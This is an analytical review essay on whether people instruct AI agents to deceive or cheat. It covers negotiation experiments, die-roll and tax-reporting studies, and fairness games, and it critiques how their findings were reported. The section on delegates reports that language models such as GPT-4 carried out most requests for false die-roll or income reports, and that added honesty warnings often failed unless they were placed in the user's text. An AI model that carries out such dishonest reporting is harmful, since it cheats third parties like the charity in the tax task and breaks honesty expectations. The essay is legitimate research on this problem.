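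Even then, it isn't clear which came first. People who bluff and hide things may provoke unpleasant negotiations, and someone who calls her past negotiations "competitive" may be describing her own style as much as her opponents'. Study 3 avoided this problem by giving people the experience.

### Ten minutes with a tough opponent

Study 3 also came closest to real delegation. Mell and colleagues told participants that they had just bought software that could negotiate with other people for them, and asked them to program it by filling in the inventory. Participants then spent ten minutes bargaining themselves against an agent that supposedly represented someone else in the study, and filled in the inventory again afterwards. They could earn tickets in a cash lottery by scoring well.

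The two sides bargained on a research platform called IAGO. They had to divide 20 items, and each side knew only what the items were worth to itself. They communicated by choosing from ready-made phrases and pressing buttons that displayed emotions. Each side would receive a fallback score if they failed to agree.

The opponent was really one of four agents supplied by the researchers. Two of them, Pinocchio and Grumpy, made fair offers throughout. The other two, Cheshire and RedQueen, began by demanding nearly everything and gave ground slowly. Pinocchio and Cheshire were polite, while Grumpy and RedQueen were rude. When a participant complained that an offer "sucks", Grumpy replied, "Well, so does your face!" None of the four lied, and all of them answered honestly when asked which items they preferred.

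The tough agents earned 36.6 points on average, compared with 32.0 for the fair ones. Their human opponents averaged 24.7 points against tough agents and 30.0 against fair ones. Rudeness made no difference to either side's score. The toughness of the offers affected how willing participants were to deceive afterwards, but rudeness had no reliable effect.

*Welcome to the Real World* (Mell, Lucas and Gratch, 2018) had already reported this experiment, and it is the only paper that breaks the change down by type of tactic. The table shows the average ratings before and after the negotiation.

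| Tactics | Tough opponent, before | Tough opponent, after | Fair opponent, before | Fair opponent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception score | 4.10 | 4.32 | 4.30 | 3.99 |
| Misrepresentation | 3.63 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 3.84 |
| Negative emotion | 3.59 | 3.99 | 3.93 | 3.50 |

The deception score rose after people faced a tough opponent, but not significantly (p = 0.16). It fell significantly after they faced a fair one (p = 0.03), and the difference between the two changes was also significant (p = 0.02). Misrepresentation and negative emotion followed the same pattern. But people became less willing to withhold information whichever opponent they had faced, with the average falling from 5.19 to 4.91.

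This breakdown is the best evidence in the three studies that circumstances affect how willing people are to have an agent lie, as distinct from keeping quiet. Participants can't simply have been imitating the tough agents, because those agents had been honest. The two publications shouldn't count as separate findings, because they report identical averages and the same statistical test for the deception score, although the earlier one reports that 225 of 290 recruits remained after the checks and the later one reports 190 of 235.

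Mell and colleagues overstate their result when they write in their 2020 paper that people who met a tough negotiator were "much more willing" to tell their agent to lie. The people who were about to face a tough opponent happened to start out 0.33 points less willing to misrepresent things than the others, and finished 0.25 points more willing. A group that starts out unusually low by chance tends to score higher the next time it is measured, so some of the change may have had nothing to do with the opponent. The published standard errors imply that the final deception scores alone, 4.32 and 3.99, do not differ significantly.

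The loss of participants may also have affected the comparison. The final sample had 110 people who faced a tough opponent and only 80 who faced a fair one, a larger gap than random assignment would usually produce. Mell and colleagues attribute the gap to the attention checks, but they also excluded people who ran out of time. That may have happened more often with the fair agents, which left most of the items undivided until late in the negotiation. If the excluded people differed from the rest in their attitude to deception, the two groups were no longer comparable.

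The average deception score across all 190 participants was 4.18 both before and after the negotiation, so the researchers' remark that "our participants became more vicious, not less" can apply only to those who had met a tough opponent. The study also had no group that filled in the inventory twice without negotiating in between, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from tough opponents making people harsher and how much from fair ones making them gentler.

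Mell and colleagues consider several reasons why an honest but tough opponent might make people more willing to deceive. Losing points doesn't seem to fully explain the effect, which remained after they adjusted for participants' scores. They suggest that ten minutes of hard bargaining may give novices a quick lesson in negotiating, or that people respond to toughness with any tactic available to them. They didn't ask participants why they had changed their ratings.

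People may also have changed what they expect of others. In the experiments in *From belief to deceit* (Mason, Wiley and Ames, 2018), negotiators consistently overestimated how many other people approve of deception. In one study, 125 Americans on Mechanical Turk chose between three views of negotiation. 7% saw it as a game in which some deception is natural and expected, 55% preferred to weigh costs and benefits, and 38% regarded honesty as a matter of principle. Even the people who chose principle guessed that 25% of others would choose the game view, and those who chose the game view themselves guessed 47%.

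These guesses affected behaviour. Negotiators who believed that more people approve of deception were more dishonest, even after Mason and colleagues accounted for the negotiators' own ethical views. When the researchers changed what participants expected of others, the participants' honesty changed too, including in live negotiations for money. A participant who has just faced an opponent demanding nearly everything may conclude that the next one will lie, and program her agent accordingly. This is only a possibility, because Mell and colleagues didn't measure expectations. If it is right, a short negotiation can change the instructions someone gives an agent without changing her view of what is right.

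### Authorizing a tactic and using it

None of these experiments measures the gap between honesty norms and delegated deception. Studies 1 and 2 come closest to measuring M − S, the difference between delegating an act and doing it oneself, but they compare two hypothetical attitudes. They also don't measure N, because the researchers didn't ask whether a tactic is acceptable. A woman might authorize a bluff she considers slightly shabby, or she might think bluffing is fine but give it a low rating when she imagines doing it in person because she knows she blushes when she bluffs.

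The experiments have no human delegates either, so the effect could be specific to machines or the same for any go-between. Blumenthal's article says that people who programmed agents acted "similarly to as if they had engaged a lawyer", but no participants instructed a lawyer. Some experiments outside this series have even found that people program agents to behave more fairly than they would themselves.

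The ratings in Study 3 are closer to delegated choices, but every participant had an agent, so there is no comparison with what people would do for themselves. A rating of 4 out of 7 for exaggeration also doesn't specify whether the agent should exaggerate always, sometimes or only when the other side does. The ratings therefore can't be used to calculate M, the share of people who have an agent tell a particular lie.

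How well such ratings predict lying is a separate question. In *Unraveling the Tapestry of Deception and Personality* (Jahan and Mell, 2024), 258 Americans bargained for themselves against an agent, on the same platform as in Study 3. Afterwards, they rated two statements from 1 to 5: that they had been truthful throughout, and that deception had been necessary for a successful outcome.

The platform can detect certain lies because it knows the true values. The researchers counted a lie whenever someone gave false information about which items they preferred or about their fallback deal. Lying about a fallback deal is nearly the same as the car buyer's lie. Because of a technical fault, the researchers have this record for only 64 participants.

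Within that group, people who had lied rated themselves as less truthful than people who hadn't (p = 0.002, or 0.014 with a test that allows the two groups to vary by different amounts), so participants admitted their dishonesty to some extent. There was little data, however. The second test's published degrees of freedom, about 14, are possible only if the smaller group, presumably the liars, had 15 people or fewer.

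People's beliefs about whether deception is necessary are harder to connect with their behavior. Jahan and Mell found that the belief that it is necessary was stronger in people who scored high on neuroticism or openness and weaker in extraverts, but they report no test of whether the people who held this belief were the ones who lied. They suggest that extraverts deceive for practical reasons without believing that deception is necessary. They base this on extraverts describing themselves as slightly less truthful, rather than on the record of lies.

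The two statements seem to measure different things. People who scored high on openness were more likely to say both that they had been truthful and that deception was necessary. Jahan and Mell suggest a possible moral conflict, in which people stay honest while believing that dishonesty works. Some participants may instead have tended to agree with any statement they were shown. Conscientious and agreeable people also rated both statements higher, and all the personality scores came from similar statements rated on the same five-point scale. Either way, asking people whether negotiators need to deceive is a poor substitute for recording whether negotiators do deceive.

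A later experiment gives a better idea of how many people lie when they bargain for themselves. Jahan and Mell (2025), in *Decoding Negotiation Dynamics*, recruited participants through Prolific, another website for paid studies, and told them that their opponent was either a human or an AI. Participants could choose whether to share their facial expressions by webcam. Of those who kept their expressions private, 39.3% lied, compared with 16.7% of those who shared them. With 82 participants, these percentages correspond to 11 of 28 and 9 of 54, so about a quarter lied overall. Those who lied earned about four points more, after adjustment for whether they shared their expressions.

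People who planned to lie may have preferred to hide their faces, so hiding may not have caused the lying. The result still fits Lucas's suggestion that some people are uncomfortable deceiving an opponent directly, and an agent would spare them from being seen. Whether the opponent was supposedly human or an AI made no detectable difference to how many people lied, but with 82 participants, only a large difference was likely to show up.

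Jahan and Mell's participants all spoke for themselves, so the quarter who lied is an estimate of S for this kind of bargaining. Estimating M would require a study in which people program an agent for the same task, with the same money at stake, and the researchers record what the agent tells the other side.

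## Do people cheat more when a machine reports for them?

In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people cheated more when a machine reported for them than when they reported for themselves. Honesty fell by about 20 percentage points when people had to spell out the false reports, and by about 80 when they only had to turn a dial.

These experiments come closer than the negotiation studies to measuring M, the share of people who have a machine do something dishonest. Participants gave real instructions, and their pay depended on the result. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. But the tasks were reporting die rolls and declaring income, so no one had to mislead an opponent in a conversation.

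### Ten die rolls and 25 cents

For Study 1, Köbis and colleagues recruited 597 people in the United States and showed them ten die rolls on a screen. Participants earned 1 cent for reporting a 1, 2 cents for reporting a 2, and so on up to 6 cents, whatever the die had shown. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents. Reporting ten sixes earned 60 cents, so cheating could add at most 25 cents. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Zoe Rahwan describes the payoffs in euros, which makes them sound about a hundred times larger than they were.

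Researchers have used die-roll tasks in hundreds of studies, and people's reports in these tasks have predicted fare dodging, school misconduct and deceptive sales practices. But this version measures cheating better than it measures deception. In the classic task, participants roll the die in private and only they know the result. In this version, the researchers set the rolls, so they knew when a report was false. Someone who reported a 6 instead of a 3 took money she wasn't owed, but she didn't mislead the researchers about the roll. The car buyer's invented offer, by contrast, works only if the dealer believes it.

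Köbis and colleagues point out that showing the rolls on a screen also tends to make people more honest. If people had rolled a die in private, fewer of those reporting their own rolls might have been honest, and the difference between them and those who delegated might have been smaller.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to report for themselves or to use one of three interfaces. The table gives approximate honesty rates for Study 1 and for Study 2, which repeated the experiment with voluntary delegation. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

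| Condition | What participants did | They counted as honest if | Honest in Study 1 | Honest in Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Reported the ten rolls themselves | Every report matched the roll | 95% (90–98) | 95% (93–99) |
| Explicit rules | Set the number the machine should report for each possible roll | Every rule matched the roll | 75% (67–81) | 75% (67–84) |
| Example data | Chose one of three datasets to train the machine | They chose the dataset with honest reports | 50% (43–60) | 50% (37–58) |
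| Goal dial | Chose one of seven settings between accuracy and profit | They chose "maximize accuracy" | 15% (8–19) | 15% (10–25) |

Participants counted as full cheaters if they reported only sixes, told the machine to do so, chose the dataset that contained only sixes, or set the dial to "maximize profit". Anything between honesty and full cheating counted as partial cheating.

Some people may have misjudged what a machine would do after training on a given dataset, because each dataset showed ten rolls but only five of the reports. The researchers wanted to imitate programmers who look at only part of their data. They asked a separate group what a machine would do after training on each dataset, and the most common answer was correct.

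The explicit rules allow the fairest comparison with reporting in person, because someone who tells a machine to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 3 has stated the false report as plainly as someone who enters it herself. Yet cheating rose from about 5% in person to about 25% with explicit rules, so M − S is about 20 percentage points for an openly stated false report. Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected this increase, because they thought writing such a rule would feel about as bad as lying in person. Their main prediction, that the example data and the dial would produce more cheating than the other two conditions, was correct. The increase with explicit rules appeared in both studies, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

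Part of the 20 points may come from how often people had to decide. Participants reporting in person had to choose whether to cheat on each of ten rolls, while those writing rules could decide once for all ten.

### Is a middle setting on the dial a lie?

The 15% figure is harder to interpret because only one of the dial's seven settings, "maximize accuracy", counted as honest. Anyone who chose a setting even one notch away counted as at least a partial cheat.

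This is defensible if one looks at what the machine did. The dial set a target between 35, the true total, and 60, the highest possible total. The machine then picked reports at random and changed them until they added up to the target. If the settings were evenly spaced, each notch added

(60 − 35) / 6 ≈ 4.2 points.

A participant who moved the dial one notch gained about 4 cents from false reports, as much as someone reporting in person would gain by reporting a 1 as a 5 once. Both count as partial cheating, so the coding treats similar outcomes the same way.

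The decisions behind them are less alike. Someone who enters a 5 for a 1 knows exactly what she has misreported, while someone who turns the dial one notch hasn't picked any particular false report. The researchers didn't show participants how each setting would change the numbers. She could have worked out that seeking more profit meant inflating them, since there is no other way to make more profit in this task. But accuracy and profit both sound like reasonable goals, and a setting between them looks like a sensible compromise. People also tend to avoid the ends of a scale.

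According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, more than 84% of people with a dial were dishonest, and between a third and a half of them cheated fully. Random choices would have produced nearly the same honesty rate, because they would land on "maximize accuracy" one time in seven, or about 14% of the time. But carelessness can't explain everyone who chose "maximize profit". Random choices would have put about 14% of people there too, and at least 28% (a third of 84%) chose it.

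At least 28% chose the most profitable setting, whereas only 5% cheated at all in person, so even someone who doesn't count any middle setting as a lie should accept that the dial increased cheating. This difference of at least 23 points is similar to the result for explicit rules. Much of the rest of the 80-point drop depends on counting middle settings as lies. In her interview, Rahwan says that more than 80% of participants cheated when they could set a vague goal such as "maximize profit", but that figure includes everyone who chose a middle setting.

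Köbis and colleagues tested whether their results depended on how they had coded or labeled the dial. They first analyzed the size of the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest participants and cheats. The main findings held, even though a small turn of the dial has little effect on this measure. But the machine's algorithm generates the numbers, so we can't tell from them what a participant meant by her setting. In a supplementary study, the researchers relabeled the ends of the dial "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit" and found similar results. These labels may make the honest choice even less obvious, because they no longer mention accuracy and because it is odd to ask people doing a paid task to disregard profit altogether.

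In the interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Köbis describes follow-up work led by Neele Engelmann that gives better evidence of what people understood. Explaining how the system worked didn't reduce unethical use, but people were less likely to choose a setting called "maximize cheating" than one called "maximize profit". If participants had mostly turned the dial because they didn't understand it, an explanation should have discouraged some of them. It seems more likely that many understood it well enough and were put off by choosing a setting labeled as cheating. Köbis gives no figures, so it is unclear how many people the label deterred.

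### When people could keep the task

In Study 1, everyone with a machine had to use it. Study 2 had 801 participants and let those in the delegation conditions choose between using the machine and reporting for themselves. Köbis and colleagues predicted that more people would delegate with example data or a dial than with explicit rules, since example data and the dial let them cheat without saying so. But about half delegated in each case: 104 of 195 people offered explicit rules, 103 of 201 offered example data and 99 of 200 offered the dial.

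The people who chose to delegate in Study 2 were about as honest as those who were forced to in Study 1, so being forced to delegate doesn't seem to explain the cheating. The comparison with self-reporting is weaker in Study 2, though, because people who choose to delegate may differ from people who don't.

The choice makes a large difference to how much cheating there is overall. The 15% honesty rate in Study 2 leaves out everyone who was offered the dial and declined it. If those people were as honest as the control group, the share of cheats among everyone offered the dial was about

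0.495 × 0.85 + 0.505 × 0.05 ≈ 0.45,

or 45%. The same calculation for explicit rules gives about 16%. These are only estimates, but they are more useful than 85% and 25% for predicting what would happen if a company offered such a machine to the public and let people decide whether to use it.

In these two studies, the researchers assigned each participant an interface, and people with a dial cheated more often than people who had to write rules. So the results don't show that people who want to cheat look for a vague way to ask for it. A reader could get that impression from Scientific American, which reports that users were more likely to give the AI a goal that encouraged cheating than to tell it explicitly to cheat.

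### The same request to a human and a machine

Study 3 added human delegates, which the first two studies lacked, and replaced the dial and datasets with written instructions, the way people direct most current AI agents. Köbis and colleagues had 390 participants do the die-roll task in three ways, in random order: reporting for themselves, writing instructions for a human and writing instructions for a chatbot. One of the three, chosen at random, determined their pay. Before starting, participants watched short videos of honest, partly dishonest and fully dishonest reporting, including how the chatbot carried out each kind of instruction.

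To determine which instructions were dishonest, the researchers asked participants to go through ten rolls and state what they had intended the delegate to report for each. They also had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and a group of human raters classify the instructions without knowing whether the delegate was a human or a machine.

Participants said that 25% of their instructions asked for cheating, about the same proportion as with explicit rules. GPT-4 classified 26% of the instructions as requests for cheating, but human raters classified 40% that way. The raters also saw partial cheating in 25% of the instructions, while participants reported it in only 10%. Participants had a reason to make themselves look better, and the raters may have mistaken clumsy wording for a hint, so the share of instructions that asked for cheating was probably between 25% and 40%.

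None of the three methods showed that people asked machines for more cheating than they asked of humans. By the participants' own account, the share of honest instructions differed by about one percentage point between machine and human delegates. With 390 people each writing instructions for both, a large difference would probably have been visible, but a small one could have gone unnoticed, partly because people who write two instructions within a few minutes may want them to be consistent.

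The result also complicates the idea that people cheat through the dial because it is vague. Participants in Study 3 could have given a vague instruction such as "get me as much money as you can", but most asked for honest reports. One possible reason is that they could ask for honesty directly, whereas participants with a dial had to pick the one setting out of seven that meant it. The videos may also have made it harder to claim ignorance, because they showed people what the chatbot would do with a dishonest instruction. The study didn't test either explanation.

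### Income tax for the Red Cross

Study 4 repeated this design with a more realistic task. Participants first earned money by sorting odd and even numbers. They then had to declare their earnings, and 35% of whatever they declared went to the Red Cross as a tax. If E is what someone earned and R is what she reported, she kept

E − 0.35R.

Each dollar she hid therefore gained her 35 cents and cost the charity the same amount. Unlike the die-roll task, this one had an identifiable victim. Participants also generally supported the charity, rating their support at an average of 5.7 out of 7.

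Köbis and colleagues recruited 993 people but analyzed only 695. They removed 41 who were probably automated programs and 257 whose instructions made no sense for the task. Many of those 257 had asked the delegate, whose only job was to report an income, to apply the tax or change the tax rate. Each remaining participant had instructed both a human and a machine, so the exclusions can't have left different kinds of people in the two conditions. But the results describe only people who understood the task, which leaves out more than a quarter of the apparently real participants.

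On average, participants intended human delegates to declare 85.0% of their income and machines to declare 82.9%. The 2.1-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but it is small. For someone who had earned a dollar, the extra cheating through a machine was worth less than 1 cent.

Köbis and colleagues point out that a 2-point fall in tax compliance could cost a real tax authority a lot of money, which is true if the difference carries over to real taxes. But these percentages come from asking participants afterwards what they had intended. When human raters and GPT-4 read the actual instructions, neither found a significant difference between those written for humans and those written for machines.

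### Is it the machine or the go-between?

People cheat more when a machine reports for them than when they report for themselves, but the written instructions give little evidence that they cheat more through machines than through other people. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge in their abstract that requests for cheating were "not always higher" for machines than for humans.

The much larger effects of the example data and the dial don't change that, because no one used these interfaces to instruct a human. Köbis and colleagues argue that people can instruct machines in more ways than they can instruct humans, some of which encourage cheating. This is a reasonable concern about product design, but employers often give people vague goals too. A sales manager who tells her staff to meet their targets and never asks how they did it has given them something very like a dial setting. If the researchers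 had given participants a human delegate and the same dial, just as many might have turned it towards profit. Without that experiment, we can't tell how much of the 85% is due to the machine and how much to the dial.

A supplementary study does suggest that it matters whether the delegate is a machine. When participants chose a delegate by its past die-roll reports, they preferred dishonest ones, whether human or machine, but they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. M − H, the difference between what people delegate to machines and to humans, was therefore positive in this study. The main article by Köbis and colleagues doesn't report the size of the difference, so it's hard to know how much weight to give the result.

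It deserves a larger follow-up, because choosing between delegates is an ordinary way to delegate. The car buyer might compare several bargaining agents and pick the one that gets the lowest prices. If that agent gets them by inventing rival offers, she has chosen a dishonest delegate without instructing it to lie. Unlike the participants in the experiment, she may see only the prices and never learn about the lies.

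None of this measures M − N, the gap between what people delegate and what they call acceptable. Köbis and colleagues asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt, but found no clear pattern in the answers. Feeling guilty about something also isn't the same as judging it wrong for people in general. A participant who turned the dial to "maximize profit" may have thought it was fine to take an extra 25 cents from a research budget.

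### What the delegates did

How much cheating happens depends on what people ask for and on whether the delegate carries it out. To compare human delegates with machines, Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the die-roll instructions and 869 to carry out the tax instructions. These delegates could earn a bonus for reporting what the people instructing them had intended, so refusing to cheat could cost them money.

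Many people refused requests to cheat. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that humans fully carried out 42% of requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, compared with 93% for GPT-4. In the tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%. Swapping the instructions, giving humans the ones written for machines and vice versa, didn't remove the difference, so it can't be due to people writing more persuasively to chatbots.

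In the tax task, human delegates were no more likely than the machine to be completely honest, but they were much less willing to cheat to the full extent. When principals wanted to declare nothing, both the humans and the machine declared the full income 35% of the time. In another 39% of cases, the humans compromised rather than refused, declaring part of the income. The machine did this in only 4% of cases and otherwise declared nothing.

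The researchers also tried to stop four language models from complying: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3. They added one of three messages, either to the developer's instructions to the model or to the end of the principal's text. The mildest was a general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity. The second stated that misreporting a die roll (or income) is dishonest, and the third prohibited it.

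In the die-roll task, any of these messages usually made GPT-4 honest. The three newer models mostly kept cheating unless the outright prohibition appeared at the end of the principal's text. Rahwan observes that this placement is impractical, because someone who wants a machine to cheat has no reason to add a sentence forbidding it. In the tax task, the models complied with requests to cheat less often even without a message, and a message at the end of the principal's text usually made all of them except Llama honest.

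These results come from models that Köbis and colleagues ran between late 2023 and early 2025 and that developers have since replaced. Tests from 2026 in which newer models were told to deceive are a better guide to what current agents will do. The instructions people gave will probably stay informative for longer than the models' behavior, since they show what people wanted, but people may ask for different things once they have more experience with agents.

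### Most people would rather do it themselves

After trying all three methods, 74% of participants in both Study 3 and Study 4 said they would rather do similar tasks themselves in future than delegate them to a human or a machine. This preference was strongest among people who had been honest, but most of those who had cheated shared it.

Most of the people who cheated when delegating the task wanted to do it themselves in future. Rahwan says in the interview that she and her colleagues had expected people to welcome the chance to profit from cheating without bearing its full moral burden. If that had been the main attraction of delegating, the people who cheated should have been keen to delegate again.

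This may reflect how easy the tasks were rather than a dislike of handing over moral decisions. Reporting ten die rolls or a single income takes very little effort, perhaps less than writing instructions for someone else, so delegating saved participants almost no work. Many people find haggling with car dealers slow and unpleasant, and they may be much happier to delegate that. Köbis and colleagues recommend that systems always let people keep a task for themselves, or even make this the default. That could prevent some cheating in tasks as short as these, but it would do little when people want an agent because they find the task too unpleasant to do themselves.

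## Does the gap appear in other tasks and with newer AI agents?

In several experiments, people had a machine treat others more fairly or cooperatively than they did when they acted themselves, the opposite of what happened with the die rolls. These results don't contradict the evidence on cheating, because nobody in these experiments had a chance to lie. But they make it hard to argue that people generally behave worse when they hand a decision to a machine.

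### Sharing lottery tickets through an agent

The most detailed evidence comes from four experiments in *Social decisions and fairness change when people’s interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018). Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk bargained for tickets in $30 lotteries, either directly or by programming an agent to bargain for them.

The first three experiments used two simple games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 20 tickets, and if the other player refuses, neither gets anything. The impunity game is the same except that the proposer keeps her share even if the other player refuses, so she has no selfish reason to be generous. Participants made the offers in Experiment 1 and received them in Experiments 2 and 3, where the offers were always low, at 2 or 3 tickets. Participants who programmed an agent told it exactly what to offer or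 which offers to accept.

| Experiment | Participants | Measure | Directly | Through an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 197 | Average offer, out of 20 tickets | 6.39 | 7.22 |
| 2 | 198 | Unfair offers accepted | 62% | 39% |
| 3 | 300 | Unfair offers accepted | 60% | 45% |
| 4 | 96 | Negotiations that ended in a deal | 44% | 23% |
| 4 | 96 | Final demand, out of 760 points | 307 | 484 |

Only Experiment 1 measures generosity, and its result is the weakest. People offered more tickets through an agent, but the difference was less than one ticket (p = 0.043). The published standard errors give a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 1.6 tickets.

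The larger effects come from people refusing bad offers. Economists usually count this as fairness, because someone who turns down 3 tickets gives up a chance to win money to uphold an even split. Refusing could also reflect spite or hard bargaining, at least in the ultimatum game, where it punishes the proposer. Those motives can't easily explain refusals in the impunity game, which cost only the person who refuses. Since people refused more often through an agent there too, de Melo and colleagues reasonably argue that programming an agent made people stick to a principle.

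The researchers' case is weaker for Experiment 4, in which participants sold mobile phones to a buyer who never offered more than 140 of a possible 760 points. People with an agent conceded less and reached fewer deals than people who bargained directly. The researchers interpret this as concern for fairness because the buyer was unfair, but people who simply wanted a tough agent would have done the same. The comparison with direct bargaining covers only this stingy buyer, so it can't show whether people with agents would have been kinder to a reasonable one.

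According to the review by de Melo and colleagues, some earlier researchers found no difference between programming an agent and playing directly, while others found that people programmed their agents to be more demanding or more coldly rational than they were themselves.

Experiment 3 also tested whether the agent was responsible for the change. A third group had no agent but decided in advance how to respond to each possible offer, from 0 to 20 tickets. They accepted 46% of the unfair offers, almost exactly the same share as people with an agent. De Melo and colleagues conclude that deciding in advance makes people consider all the situations and look for a rule that fits them, and that fairness is an obvious rule. If so, the machine matters only because programming it forces people to decide in advance. The researchers leave open whether instructing a human representative would have the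 same effect, so these experiments measure M − S for fairness but not M − H.

### Air conditioning and a shared fund

A follow-up by de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, studied the same question with self-driving cars. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans recruited online each played ten rounds with three other people. Whenever their imaginary car stopped, they could turn on the air conditioning for their own comfort or leave it off to save energy for everyone's benefit. Half decided at that moment, and half programmed the car beforehand. Those who programmed the car left the air conditioning off significantly more often.

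In USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), Gratch explains that the researchers had expected the opposite, because earlier work on human go-betweens suggested that AI representatives might make people more selfish. But the result held up in further experiments, with 1,225 volunteers in all, including a version of the dilemma that didn't involve cars. The researchers think the immediate reward is less tempting to someone who is planning ahead. For example, someone programming a car beforehand isn't hot yet, so they are less tempted to choose the air conditioning than a driver who is already hot at a traffic light.

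Pacific Standard reports that people still cooperated more when they could change the program at any time. This suggests that the agent didn't increase cooperation just by locking people into a decision.

Driving also provides a counterexample, *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado et al., 2023), in which people steered real remote-controlled cars over the internet. Drivers normally develop a norm of taking turns to give way, but automatic safety systems weakened it, and it could collapse when drivers were able to leave coordination to the machine. These drivers let the car handle the encounter, whereas those in the air-conditioning experiments had to work out what they wanted the car to do. Thinking about the other person may be what makes people more considerate, so an agent that makes this unnecessary could make them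 less considerate.

In the same press release, de Melo mentions another finding about self-driving cars that comes closer to the gap between the norms people endorse and the choices they delegate. People want other people's cars to save as many lives as possible, even if that harms the driver, but want their own car to protect its driver. The air-conditioning experiments couldn't reveal such a gap because they recorded only what people did.

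Cooperation also seemed to rise in a game that resembles climate policy. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) put people in groups of six and gave each person 40 units of experimental money. In each of ten rounds, each player put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reached 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90% chance that everyone would lose everything. The fair share was 2 units per round, but a player who put in nothing could keep all 40 if the others made up the difference.

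When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. In another version, each person chose one of five ready-made agents, and 13 of 15 groups succeeded. The agents' strategies ranged from never contributing to always contributing 4 units. In a third version, people set an agent's rules, including how it should react to the others' contributions, and 7 of 8 groups succeeded.

With so few groups, chance could easily account for the improvement. Pooling the two kinds of delegation gives 20 successes in 23 groups, compared with 8 in 12, and Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.20. The agents people chose provide some further evidence. Fernández Domingos and colleagues used a model based on how humans play this game to predict how often people would choose each ready-made agent. People chose the most generous agent more often than predicted and were less likely than predicted to choose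 the one that never contributed.

The agents that people set up themselves were less clearly generous. About 41% of them compensated for others, which mostly meant contributing when the rest of the group had put in too little. This can save a group from disaster, but the researchers describe it as mostly selfish because such a player lets others pay if they are willing to. Earnings were more unequal with agents than without them, so delegation may have helped groups succeed without making them fairer.

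Fernández Domingos and colleagues think the agents helped by holding people to a plan. Someone playing in person may start by contributing her share and then hold back because she fears that others won't contribute theirs, but an agent keeps following the plan. The air-conditioning results were explained differently, and there the effect persisted even when people could change their minds. Both explanations may be true, since a long game with strangers gives people more reasons to abandon a plan than a traffic light does.

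### A fair agent can still lie

The simplest way to reconcile these results with the evidence on cheating is to distinguish fairness, which concerns who gets what, from honesty, which concerns what someone is led to believe. The car buyer could tell her agent to settle for a price that leaves the dealer a decent profit, but to invent a rival offer so that he agrees sooner. She could also have it demand a ruinous discount without lying, much as the tough opponents designed by Mell and colleagues did.

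The players in these games could only name a number, accept or refuse an offer, or decide how much to contribute. They couldn't send messages or lie about what the tickets were worth to them. Someone who cares about the dealer's interests probably has less reason to deceive him, so fairness and honesty may go together in practice. Showing that would require a task in which people can lie and be unfair independently of each other.

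The difference between planning and acting in the moment is of limited use as an explanation. In the die-roll task, people who gave the machine explicit rules settled every case beforehand, almost exactly as those who decided in advance did in Experiment 3 of de Melo and colleagues. If deciding in advance generally made people behave better, they should have been at least as honest as people who reported for themselves, but their honesty rate was about 75%, compared with about 95% for those who reported for themselves.

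The difference may be partly due to how much room each task left for improvement. People who offer 6.4 of 20 tickets can easily become fairer or less fair. But in the die-roll task, 95% of people were already honest, so the task could detect a large drop in honesty from delegation but hardly any rise.

Planning ahead may also spare people what they would feel when they act. At the traffic light that is temptation, and in the die-roll task it is the slight discomfort of entering a number they know is false. If so, deciding in advance helps when the feeling is greed and does harm when it is guilt. No experiment described here has tested this idea. One test would be to add a group to the die-roll task who write down in advance what they will report themselves, without a machine. If about 95% of them were honest, the extra cheating would be due to the machine, and if only about 75% were, it would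 be due to the early decision.

The interfaces also differed, because the ticket games had no equivalent of the goal dial. Participants had to name the exact offer or approve each division, so nobody could be greedy without being explicit about it. In the phone negotiation, people trained the agent with examples, but they supplied every answer themselves instead of picking a ready-made set of data. An interface that requires precise instructions might well produce fairer agents than one with a setting called "maximize profit". Adding such a dial to the ultimatum game would be an easy way to test this. This difference can explain why honesty dropped so much with the dial, but not why it also fell with explicit rules, which were just as precise as the instructions in the ticket games.

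The incentives also differed. A false die report always paid more than a true one. In the common-fund game, a selfish player still had a good reason to contribute, because she would probably lose everything if the group failed. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe a similar split in their review of research on human delegates. When people could delegate the decision about how much money to give away, they chose representatives who gave the least. But in games where a group has to reach a target together, choosing a representative increased contributions. This suggests that the task affects which way delegation changes behavior, whether the delegate is a human or a machine.

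Bargaining over a car is partly cooperative and partly competitive. Buyer and dealer both lose out if they fail to reach a deal, but within a deal, every dollar the buyer saves comes from the dealer. An invented offer helps the buyer get a lower price, but it may endanger the deal if the dealer checks it. So neither the cooperative results nor the die-roll results give a good estimate of how often people would tell an AI agent to lie this way.

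### What people tell language models to do

None of the fairness experiments used language models. Their agents followed fixed rules or carried out decisions people had already made, whereas a current bargaining agent is given a few sentences of instruction and chooses its own words. Ideally, one would collect the instructions people give such agents and count how many include a request to bluff or lie.

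Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held an international competition in which people wrote instructions (prompts) for language model agents that then bargained with each other. The 278 contestants were recruited through LinkedIn and negotiation courses and came from more than 40 countries. Their agents completed 180,098 negotiations over the price of furniture, the terms of a lease and a job contract. Prizes went to agents that did well for themselves, found deals good for both sides, left the other side satisfied and finished quickly. The main article doesn't report how many of the prompts asked an agent to bluff or lie, but the prompts could be used to count this.

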